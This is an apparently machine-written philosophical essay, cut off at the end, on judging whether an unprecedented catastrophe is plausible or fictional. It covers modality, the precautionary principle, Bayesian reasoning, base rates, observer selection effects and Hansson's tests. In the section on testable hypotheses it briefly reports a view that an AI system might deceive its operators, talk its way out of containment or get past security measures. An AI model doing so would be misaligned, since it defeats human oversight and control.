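# How to judge whether a catastrophic risk is plausible or merely fictional

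## What it means to call a catastrophe plausible, unprecedented or fictional

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some hazards of this size, such as pandemics, have a long history. Others have never happened, and people who warn of them often hear, sometimes rightly, that they are describing science fiction. An unprecedented hazard is a harm that has never occurred but that known science does not rule out. It looks much like an invented hazard because neither has had any victims.

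Governments cannot always wait until a risk has harmed people before deciding how to respond. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma" in the case of AI. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The same problem arose long before AI with asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, decision-makers disregarded the chance of lung disease because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time scientists had established it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But a ministry that stockpiles against an imaginary danger has less money to prepare for real ones.

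### Possible, feasible, plausible, probable

"That could never happen" has several meanings, and people can easily switch between them mid-argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot". No one can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. No one can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out. These claims all seem true, but for different reasons, and a person can accept that something cannot happen in one sense while denying it in another.

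In one hypothetical plague, an infection raises the dead, who walk about and bite the living. In another, a previously unknown virus spreads from person to person before its carriers feel ill.

Both are logically possible, which means only that they are consistent with the laws of logic. (A pedant could define death as irreversible, and then a risen corpse would be like a married bachelor. But that is a point about the word, and the thing at the door would still be biting.)

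Corpses that walk for months would violate physical law, because muscles need a steady supply of energy and a body without breath or pulse soon runs out. Known biology does not, however, rule out a virus that multiplies and leaves the body before its carrier notices any symptoms.

A hazard is technically feasible if someone could bring it about with the means available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* separates theoretical physical possibility from technological possibility, and the difference matters when people would have to build the hazard. Laboratory skills matter a great deal to the risk that someone will make a virus, but not to the risk that one will evolve in the wild. Feasibility can also change over time, so a prediction that people will build something in twenty years is not refuted by their inability to build it today.

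A catastrophe is plausible when the evidence for it is good enough to justify investigation or precaution, even if it is not likely. Being possible is not enough. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for any argument that draws a conclusion only from the fact that something could happen, and points out that people can make an unlimited number of them. For example, either taking or not taking almost any action might set off a social conflict that ends in a war.

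The precautionary principle is a family of rules saying that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Writers on the principle disagree about most things, but according to Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, they seem to agree that a threat must be "a realistic possibility, rather than a far-fetched fantasy". They therefore need a minimum threshold of evidence, below which people may ignore a threat.

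How plausibility relates to probability is less settled. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik holds that a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable. On this view, scientific arguments from coherence, analogy or precedent can make a threat credible even if we think it almost impossible. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews the definitions in use and concludes that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is. Hopster, whose position is closer to that paper's, holds that anyone who can identify a real possibility (an outcome that some evidence shows could happen in this world) must have some evidence for it, and can in principle express that evidence as a probability, however rough.

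This seems the better account, because if nearly impossible threats can count as plausible, the word does little to distinguish the virus from the walking corpse. A plausible threat can still be improbable. Hopster imagines scientists estimating a 1–18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable. That range counts as "unlikely" on the UN climate panel's scale, but Hopster thinks the label sends the wrong message because a possibility of that size is "very real".

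### What the science-fiction charge can mean

The science-fiction charge is the objection that a predicted catastrophe is fiction and so not worth taking seriously. Critics who make it may mean that the prediction contradicts known science, that it lacks evidence so far, or that it resembles a film.

A contradiction with known science counts against the claim itself, regardless of who makes it or how terrible the predicted catastrophe would be. If muscles cannot run without energy, for example, a zombie plague is impossible. The critic must name the science and show that the claim conflicts with it. A claim that contradicts itself fails in the same way, and some critics of AI risk say that predictions of AI catastrophe do this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that these predictions imagine a machine capable enough to destroy the world,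 yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. If that description is fair, no further evidence could make the predictions plausible, but its fairness can be debated on the merits.

Saying that a catastrophe is unlikely is different from saying that there is little evidence for it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Unlikely" is an estimate, which Mitchell based on a belief that a superintelligent system would care about human values. "Speculative" describes how much people know at present, which can change even if the danger stays the same.

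The harder people have looked for evidence without finding it, the more its absence counts against a claim. Suppose laboratories had tested thousands of healthy contacts of patients with the new virus and found it in none of them. That would be a good reason to doubt that people without symptoms spread it. If nobody had tested any healthy contacts, the lack of reports would give little reason to doubt it.

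A prediction's resemblance to a film is not by itself an objection to it. Film-makers have told both plague stories many times, so the resemblance doesn't help anyone decide which of the two to worry about. It may help to explain why a prediction grips people, or why some of them believe it on weak grounds. A critic who suspects this still has to check where the belief came from.

People tend to make these complaints together. In the same reconstruction, Andreessen also objects that the predictions contain no testable hypotheses, and adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* marks as implicit the argument's premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. This premise most needs defending, and whether it is true depends on what "extraordinary" means.

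### Contradicted, or only new

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which he used in 1979 when writing about topics such as levitation and alien visitors. Sagan never defined "extraordinary", as Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*. Marcello Truzzi, who had put forward a stronger version of the slogan, said that something is extraordinary when it is unexpected, but "unexpected" is also vague, and what people expect varies with their experience. Mary Murphy, in the discussion *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, adds that what counts as ordinary depends on prevailing theory, and so partly on who has been doing the science.

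Deming finds a better definition in David Hume's eighteenth-century essay on miracles. On this reading, a claim is extraordinary if a large body of established evidence contradicts it, and not merely because it is new, startling or unpopular. Hume's example is a piece of lead that stays in the air when someone lets go of it. People have watched lead fall innumerable times, and anyone who claims the opposite needs evidence that outweighs all those observations.

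Flight illustrates the distinction. The claim that a stone will float when released is extraordinary, but the claim that people could build a heavier-than-air flying machine was not, even before anyone had done it. Everyone had seen heavy objects fall, but as Deming writes, "a stone is not an airplane," and those objects had no wings or engines.

Deming thinks scientists themselves confuse the size of an event with evidence against it. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. They cited sediments of the right age containing glass spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fire. Two critics called the idea an "extraordinary claim" and warned that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up scientific credibility. Whether or not the impact happened, "spectacular" describes the size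 of the event and doesn't identify any evidence that the event would contradict.

Deming takes the point too far with cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear heat at ordinary temperatures. Deming says critics could call that claim extraordinary only if they had a very large number of failed trials identical to the new one in every respect. By that standard even the plague of the dead would not be extraordinary, since nobody has tested its particular germ on a corpse. General knowledge about cells and energy counts against such a plague, and people have tested that knowledge so widely that it covers cases nobody has tried. The established evidence therefore has to include well-tested theory as well as direct trials. The distinction then holds up, with the plague of the dead as an extraordinary claim and the silent virus as merely a new one.

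### False alarms, missed warnings and Bayes' rule

People sorting real hazards from imaginary ones will make two kinds of mistakes. They will treat some harmless things as dangerous, which statisticians call a type I error, or false alarm, and some dangerous things as harmless, which is a type II error, or missed warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antivirus software, which can flag a harmless program or let a malicious one through. Given the same evidence, requiring stronger proof that something is dangerous leads to fewer false alarms but more missed warnings.

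Scientists usually guard more against false alarms than against missed dangers, because a false claim, once accepted, can distort scientific knowledge for a long time. A regulator who wrongly believes that a substance is safe may cause a disaster, so several philosophers argue that regulators should tolerate more false alarms than scientists do. A scientist who says "nobody has established this" and an official who orders precautions anyway can therefore both be acting reasonably on the same data.

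That still leaves the question of how far a given piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule answers it, most simply in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds a person starts with, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold after seeing the evidence. The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

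Suppose doctors find a new virus and start with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that it spreads before symptoms appear. They then find a cluster of cases that is three times as probable if the virus spreads this way as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second, independent cluster that is equally strong evidence would bring them to even odds.

*The Bayesian audit* (Costa, 2026) applies the same figures to a well-known psychology experiment in which students reportedly walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. The result had a Bayes factor of about 3, and Costa concludes that it could not support the confident claim based on it. The 25% for the virus is not proof either, but a health ministry would be foolish to ignore it.

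The dead rising has a much lower prior probability. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* discusses a similar case, experiments that seemed to show psychic powers, for which critics had assumed a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ for illustration. A statistically significant result at the usual threshold can multiply the odds by 20 at most, which raises them to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Passing even odds would take sixteen independent results of that strength, and long before then a shared mistake or a hoax would be the better explanation.

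So Sagan's slogan has a sound reading that doesn't require a special category of evidence. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* defends the slogan because it is reasonable to use prior knowledge, and so to ask for more evidence before accepting a claim that conflicts with it. The same lecture warns that relying on prior knowledge can be disastrous when people settle too early on a belief based on incomplete or inaccurate information.

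The starting probability is the weak point in assessing an unprecedented hazard. *Beyond 'significance'* describes the difficulty of judging a finding when no relevant earlier evidence exists, which is notorious among statisticians as the "Problem of Priors". Two people who start at 10% and 10⁻²⁰ can both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and remain about as far apart as they were.

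There are four main views on where to draw the line between plausible and fictional catastrophes. Some people require a precedent, so that a base rate (how often similar events have happened) can supply the starting odds, and they demand extraordinary evidence for anything unprecedented. Others consider a hazard worth attention once someone has shown a known mechanism, the chain of causes by which it would produce the harm. A third group holds that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before they take precautions. Finally, some critics want to start by examining the story and the people who tell it, asking why it persuades people and who gains when they believe it.

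## The view that a claimed catastrophe needs a precedent or extraordinary evidence

David Hume proposed an early version of the demand for a precedent or extraordinary evidence in 1748, as a rule for judging reports of miracles. He argued that we should believe the witnesses only if it would be a greater miracle for them to be lying or mistaken than for the event to have happened. People lie and make mistakes every day, but the dead don't come back to life, so a lie or a mistake is the likelier explanation for a report of a resurrection.

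Hume also discussed events that merely lie outside a person's experience. An Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost, and Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly". The prince had never been anywhere cold, so frost didn't contradict his experience, but it was unlike anything he had seen and therefore needed strong testimony. The prince was wrong, but Hume's rule concerns what to believe on the evidence available, so anyone who follows it will sometimes reject true reports.

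Hume was more open to claims of catastrophe than some people who now quote the essay. He imagined writers in every language recording eight days of total darkness over the whole earth, starting on 1 January 1600. He thought we should believe them, partly because we see so much decay in nature that a sign of its breakdown is not beyond belief.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put numbers on this kind of reasoning in 1814. In his example, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who is right nine times in ten watches someone draw a ball and reports that it was white. In 10,000 such draws, the witness would correctly report a white ball about 9 times and mistakenly report one about 999 times. The report therefore has less than a 1% chance of being true.

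Now suppose the urn holds tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the same witness reports number 79. Drawing that number is just as unlikely as drawing the white ball, but the report is still 90% likely to be true, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and would seldom have picked 79. A report of a rare event is therefore doubtful only if people often make that kind of report by mistake. Mistaken prophets have announced the end of the world many times, so another announcement seems doubtful for the same reason as the report of the white ball.

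Carl Sagan's slogan that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" expresses the same view, but he did not use it to dismiss every unprecedented catastrophe. In 1983 he and four colleagues warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and cool the earth. Nothing like this had happened before, and they supported the warning by calculating how much sunlight the smoke and dust would block.

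### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Marc Andreessen applies a stricter standard, objecting that predictions of AI catastrophe contain no testable hypotheses. In the reconstruction of his argument in *Why They Disagree*, he treats such claims as religious speculation. In his own essay for the venture capital firm a16z, he asks what the hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complains that the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

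That complaint is fair against anyone who gives that answer, but some people give a better one. *Why They Disagree* compares Andreessen's argument with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky identifies a critical moment, when a system becomes able to deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. According to the comparison, the two disagree about how likely the catastrophe is because they disagree about whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the story of an escape is coherent.

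Researchers can test whether a system finds security holes or deceives the people running it, but not whether it would go on to kill everyone, because a positive result would kill the researchers too. Andreessen's demand is therefore reasonable for the early steps of Yudkowsky's argument but impossible to meet for the last one.

### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a narrower case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has a probability of AI wiping out humanity that a government could properly act on, not that it could never happen. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic.

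The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried counting animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three because none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

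A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model of how the world works. Real cases rarely allow a pure deduction, but Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impacts come close. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have nothing comparable for AI. Some assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a brain, but this is much less certain than the assumptions behind the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

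Narayanan and Kapoor accept the asteroid estimate even though no human has ever witnessed an impact that destroyed world agriculture. With this exception, the view requires a precedent for the process, which the small impacts provide, but not for the catastrophe itself.

The remaining way to estimate the probability is to rely on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these numbers as guesses, and point out that in a 2022 tournament the more worried AI experts put the chance of extinction at least 100 times higher than the less worried professional-grade forecasters did. The participants' written reasons contained the kind of speculation anyone might offer, and no quantitative models.

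Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record, which can justify trusting election forecasts, does not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would call a one-in-a-million risk a 1% risk. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster makes this error on only one event in a hundred, and each error worsens the score very little. When the two judge different sets of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under a common scoring rule. If both judged the same events, luck would affect them alike and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but that is still more than anyone makes. The same rule imposes an infinite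 penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

If nobody can justify an estimate of 10% for these reasons, nobody can justify one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected beneath the essay that they cannot be confident of that if the uncertainty is so deep. They defend their position by arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle about who has to persuade whom, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is small.

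Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark scores, but doubt that the same skill carries over to predicting extinction. They compare this to a forecaster with a good record on elections, who would not be trusted after announcing an alien landing.

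They kept to this position in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which predicts the most likely course of AI without attaching probabilities. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress. These claims are about how the technology behaves, so people can debate them without settling whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction.

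### What 80 quiet years show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. Suppose the chance of its happening is p each year, and the same every year. The probability of 80 quiet years in a row is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 80 times, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%:

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.037

Statisticians call 3.7% a year the 95% upper bound, because a higher risk would have produced such a long spell without nuclear use less than one time in twenty. But that is still a very large risk. It would mean a 31% chance of nuclear use in the next ten years and 95% in the next 80. The quiet years are consistent with that risk, though they fit a risk of almost zero better, so they offer little reassurance.

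Dividing three by the number of years without an event gives a rough 95% upper confidence bound on its annual probability. Getting that bound down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such years. For a technology that has existed for only ten years, the exact calculation gives a bound of 26% a year, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that the risk is low.

Laplace had a rule for making a best guess, rather than setting an upper bound. Someone who knows nothing about a hazard except that it hasn't happened in n years should put the chance of it happening next year at 1 in n + 2. After 80 years that is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. Laplace used the same reasoning to calculate that after 5,000 years of sunrises, the odds on another were 1,826,214 to 1. But he added at once that the odds are far greater for someone who understands why the sun rises.

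These calculations also assume that each year is like the last. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers what would happen if someone extrapolated from the deaths AI has caused so far. They would probably get a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current AI, not the future systems people are worried about.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

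A longer record can give a much stronger bound. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from fossils which show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes would end the species at an average rate of μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving until now at the higher rate, and about a 10% chance at the lower one. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. These limits rely only on how long humans have survived, so they cover all natural hazards,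 including asteroids, supervolcanoes and any that scientists have yet to discover.

The calculation, however, works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so it excludes dangers our ancestors never faced. For almost all of humanity's 200,000 years, nobody could split an atom or engineer a virus, so we can't infer from those years how long a species with these abilities lasts.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate they allow. Both Kennedy's odds and the one in a thousand are guesses. If either was five times too high, the risk was slightly below that highest natural rate, though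 still well above the probable limit of 1 in 87,000.

Humanity's record of survival still has some use for judging natural hazards that modern life makes worse. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the ancestral risk by more than 14, and perhaps by more than 870. That person can then say which changes raised the risk so much, and others can check.

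### The choice of record

Forecasters estimate a hazard's base rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and any hazard belongs to many such classes. For the natural extinction of humanity, two reference classes give base rates that differ by a factor of more than 50. If we count humans as an ordinary mammal, one of the higher estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite implies a risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year. If we suppose that only a mass extinction could cause our extinction, the 18 in the past 541 million years imply a risk of about 1 in 30 million a year.

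The mammal figure is probably too high, because most mammals live in fewer places than humans do. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to cause extinction. The figure from mass extinctions may be too low, because it leaves out natural causes that strike one species at a time, such as a disease. Both figures are small, and few decisions would depend on which is more accurate.

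The choice of reference class matters much more for AI. The base rate of human extinction is zero among new technologies, but well above zero among encounters between a human species and a more capable rival, because our own lineage probably drove some other human species extinct. Neither class includes a case in which a species designed its own rival.

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, thinks that even seemingly unique political events belong to classes of similar events that forecasters can use. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote the example, agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think extinction by AI is too unusual for the method to work. They seem right about numerical estimates. A forecaster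 could report a range across several classes, but a range from no risk to extinction like the Neanderthals' would not help anyone decide what to do.

### Records that only survivors can read

People who study past extinctions belong to a species that hasn't gone extinct, and this can distort what they find. Suppose humans could evolve only after ten million years without a large asteroid impact. Anyone who looked back would then find ten million years without one, however often large asteroids strike planets in general, so they couldn't infer from those years that impacts are rare. Statisticians call this distortion an observer selection effect.

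The same problem might affect the 200,000-year record, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled it. They assume that after a human species appears, it must still take some step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step can come early or late, a high risk of extinction would tend to show up as a short history. If species typically lasted a thousand years, the few that developed science would have to do it quickly, and their scholars would look back on about a thousand years of history rather than the 200,000 we see. In the simplest model, correcting for selection at most doubles the upper limits.

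The correction is much larger if developing science takes a fixed time. If every species needs 195,000 years to do it, every species with scientists has survived at least that long, and only our most recent 5,000 years are evidence about the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because human development has varied so much. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

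They also check the limits against disasters that other species went through. The most severe eruption of the past two million years took place about 74,000 years ago. If humans had survived it only by luck, their closest relatives should have suffered badly, but most great apes show no sign of a collapse in numbers at that time.

No other species has built nuclear weapons, so nobody can run that check on them. But selection hides only the catastrophes that leave no one to record them. If half of humanity had survived a nuclear war in 1962, we would know about it, so the past 80 years without nuclear war are real evidence, though weak, about wars of that kind. They are weaker evidence about wars that would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record will find no such war, however high the risk was.

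### Waiting for the first case

People who insist on a precedent can confirm some hazards only after they have occurred. With many hazards that is harmful but bearable, because others can learn from what happened to the first victims, but extinction would leave nobody to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

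Defenders of this view answer that governments must still set priorities, and that they rightly do little about alien invasion. People can invent alarms faster than anyone can investigate them. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* gives several examples, including video games so absorbing that people stop having children. The essay also suggests that universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have condemned humanity to dwindle away. A government that acted on every argument of this sort would never permit a new technology and would have no principled way to decide where to stop.

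This is a good reason to require some minimum of evidence. It is a weaker reason to require a precedent, because a strict precedent rule would make governments ignore a civilization-ending asteroid as well as the video games. Narayanan and Kapoor take the asteroid seriously because scientists have counted the small impacts and can calculate what a large one would do.

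## The view that a known mechanism is enough

Some philosophers think a hazard deserves attention if accepted science describes a mechanism for it, even if the harm has never happened. For them, a calculation like the one for asteroids can be enough without a count of smaller cases. Sagan and his colleagues based their 1983 warning about nuclear winter mainly on such a calculation, because no smaller nuclear winters had occurred.

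In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a simple version of the precautionary principle, under which a scientifically plausible mechanism leading from an activity to a catastrophe is enough to justify action against the activity. Most defenders of the view require more than a plausible mechanism, but they disagree about what else is needed.

### Acting without a probability

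In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, sets out when a government should act to prevent a disaster whose probability nobody can calculate. The possible loss must be massive and significantly likely, and prevention must not cost too much. Shue thinks we can know that the loss is significantly likely without a number if scientists understand the mechanism well and can see the conditions for it accumulating.

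Climate change meets this test. The physicist John Tyndall showed by 1861 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and instruments now record the gas building up in the air. Whether prevention costs too much depends on how large the loss would be and what else the money could do. Shue would not spend money on cutting emissions if it would otherwise save millions of people from starvation, but he doubts that anyone has to make that choice.

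Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, calls the condition about likelihood the "anti-paranoia requirement", because it stops people from reacting to every disaster they can imagine. If all the oxygen on earth burst into flame, everyone would die, but nobody knows of any mechanism that could make this happen. A known mechanism is not enough by itself. Physicists understand how a passing star could pull the earth out of its orbit, but astronomers see no star on course to do so.

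Shue also argues that people mistakenly move from "we can't see what the probability is" to "it must be too small to see", although things can be invisible for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that the lack of a number doesn't prove safety, but they leave the burden of proof with anyone who wants to restrict what others do. Shue thinks people can meet that burden by pointing to a mechanism whose conditions are accumulating.

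The requirement can be hard to apply in time, as the case of the West Antarctic ice sheet shows. In 2007 the UN climate panel judged that the ice sheet was unlikely to collapse this century, and in 2010 Shue did not count its collapse among the dangers that met the requirement. In 2014 researchers reported signs that an irreversible collapse had begun, in a region where one ice stream had been out of balance since before 1996. Shue concluded that the last chance to prevent the collapse had passed before most people noticed.

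That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The title of one of the 2014 papers says only that a collapse is "potentially under way", and in 2021 Hopster still treated the tipping point as uncertain. But Shue is right to worry about the delay. The glaciologist J. H. Mercer warned in 1978 that the loss of this ice would probably be the first disastrous result of burning fossil fuels. People therefore knew of a mechanism 36 years before observations suggested that the collapse had started, and anyone who waits for both before acting may act too late.

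### Credible threats and realistic outcomes

David Resnik argues that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. In 2003 he proposed that scientists judge plausibility by the standards they already apply to hypotheses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent, precision and simplicity. Resnik also mentions consistency.

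Resnik does not explicitly list a mechanism among the standards, but a threat with a good mechanism will usually meet several of them. The mechanism shows how the threat fits with the rest of science and makes the prediction more precise. Analogy can help when part of the mechanism is missing. For example, asbestos fibres damage the lungs, which is a reason to test whether some nanoparticles (particles less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across) do too.

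*The Idea of Precaution* sets a stricter standard for new biotechnologies. A hypothesis about harm must explain something, cohere with other knowledge, be testable and survive organized scepticism such as peer review, and it counts as plausible if there are good reasons to think it correct. Many hypotheses about unprecedented catastrophes would fail if "testable" meant that someone had to test the whole prediction, but scientists can often test the steps in the prediction separately. For example, they can measure how much sunlight a given quantity of soot absorbs without causing a nuclear winter.

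Stephen Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes comes from a problem with a decision rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, whose worst outcome is 6, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. Someone following the rule would then give up a likely gain of 8 to avoid an unlikely loss of 1.

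In 2006, Gardiner argued that maximin is a reasonable form of the precautionary principle only under four conditions. Decision-makers must have little or no reliable information about probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. Finally, they must consider only realistic outcomes.

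Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it has to be limited to realistic outcomes. Without this limit, whoever imagined the most horrible outcome would decide what everyone else did. But Gardiner requires only that outcomes be realistic "in some appropriate sense", so people still need a way to tell which ones are.

### Hansson's two tests

Sven Ove Hansson offers tests for weeding out some weak warnings without estimating any probabilities. They apply to mere possibility arguments, which say either that we should not take an action because it could lead to a bad result (the negative form) or that we should take it because it could lead to a good one (the positive form).

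Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down. He loses nothing by doing so, whereas a ban on a new technology also prevents whatever good it might have done.

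The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Critics of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules, warned that it could produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour. Similar implants might also let disabled people move and feel parts of their bodies again, so a warning that mentions only mind control is incomplete.

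Hansson works through a longer exchange about flying robots the size of insects. A critic says that armies could use them to attack. A defender replies that armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might reduce the risk of war if each side knew what the other was doing. The critic adds that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender answers that the robots would also make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't declare a winner, but by this point both sides have had to state their assumptions about war and terrorism, which they hadn't done when the critic first mentioned an attack.

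The test of alternative causes is whether the harm, or one just as bad, would be equally plausible without the action. Some critics said that nanotechnology could create a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do the same, including whatever technology received the money instead. The divide is therefore a poor reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular, though it may justify worrying about inequality.

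Hansson applies the same test to promised benefits. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. Until someone outlines how the process would work, the hope of cheap fresh water supports research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

Researchers have thoroughly studied whether the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, and found no connection. The claim that it does would fail both tests even without that research. With no data, it would be just as plausible that the vaccine protects against autism, or that something else in a small child's life causes it.

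A successful counterexample in these tests only cancels the original argument, as Hansson acknowledges in a note, unless the opposite effect matters more than the feared one. In another note, Hansson counts an opposite effect as equally plausible if nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible. A warning therefore survives only if the person giving it knows more about the path to the harm than anyone knows about a path to some equally large benefit. A known mechanism can provide that knowledge.

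Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, regards arguments that set one possible effect against another, as these do, as weak and preliminary. People can use them to start a debate, but a more detailed analysis will replace them. That seems right, and Hansson himself calls the tests only a beginning.

Hansson suggests taking the remaining warnings more seriously if the hazard is new, has no clear limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system in balance. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, met all three conditions. Chemists had introduced them only around 1930, they spread through the whole atmosphere and lasted for decades, and they rose into a layer where sunlight constantly makes and destroys ozone. These conditions can't show that harm will follow, but scientists can use them to decide where to look for a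 mechanism that nobody has yet described.

### Shown to be possible, or not shown to be impossible

People who agree that a threat must be possible can still disagree about who has to show that it is. The philosopher Gregor Betz addresses this problem for climate forecasts in *What’s the worst case?* (2010), because scientists cannot always assign reliable probabilities to what the climate may do. As Curry (2019) explains, Betz calls an outcome possible if it is consistent with our relevant background knowledge. He distinguishes outcomes that someone has shown to be possible from outcomes that someone has described but nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible.

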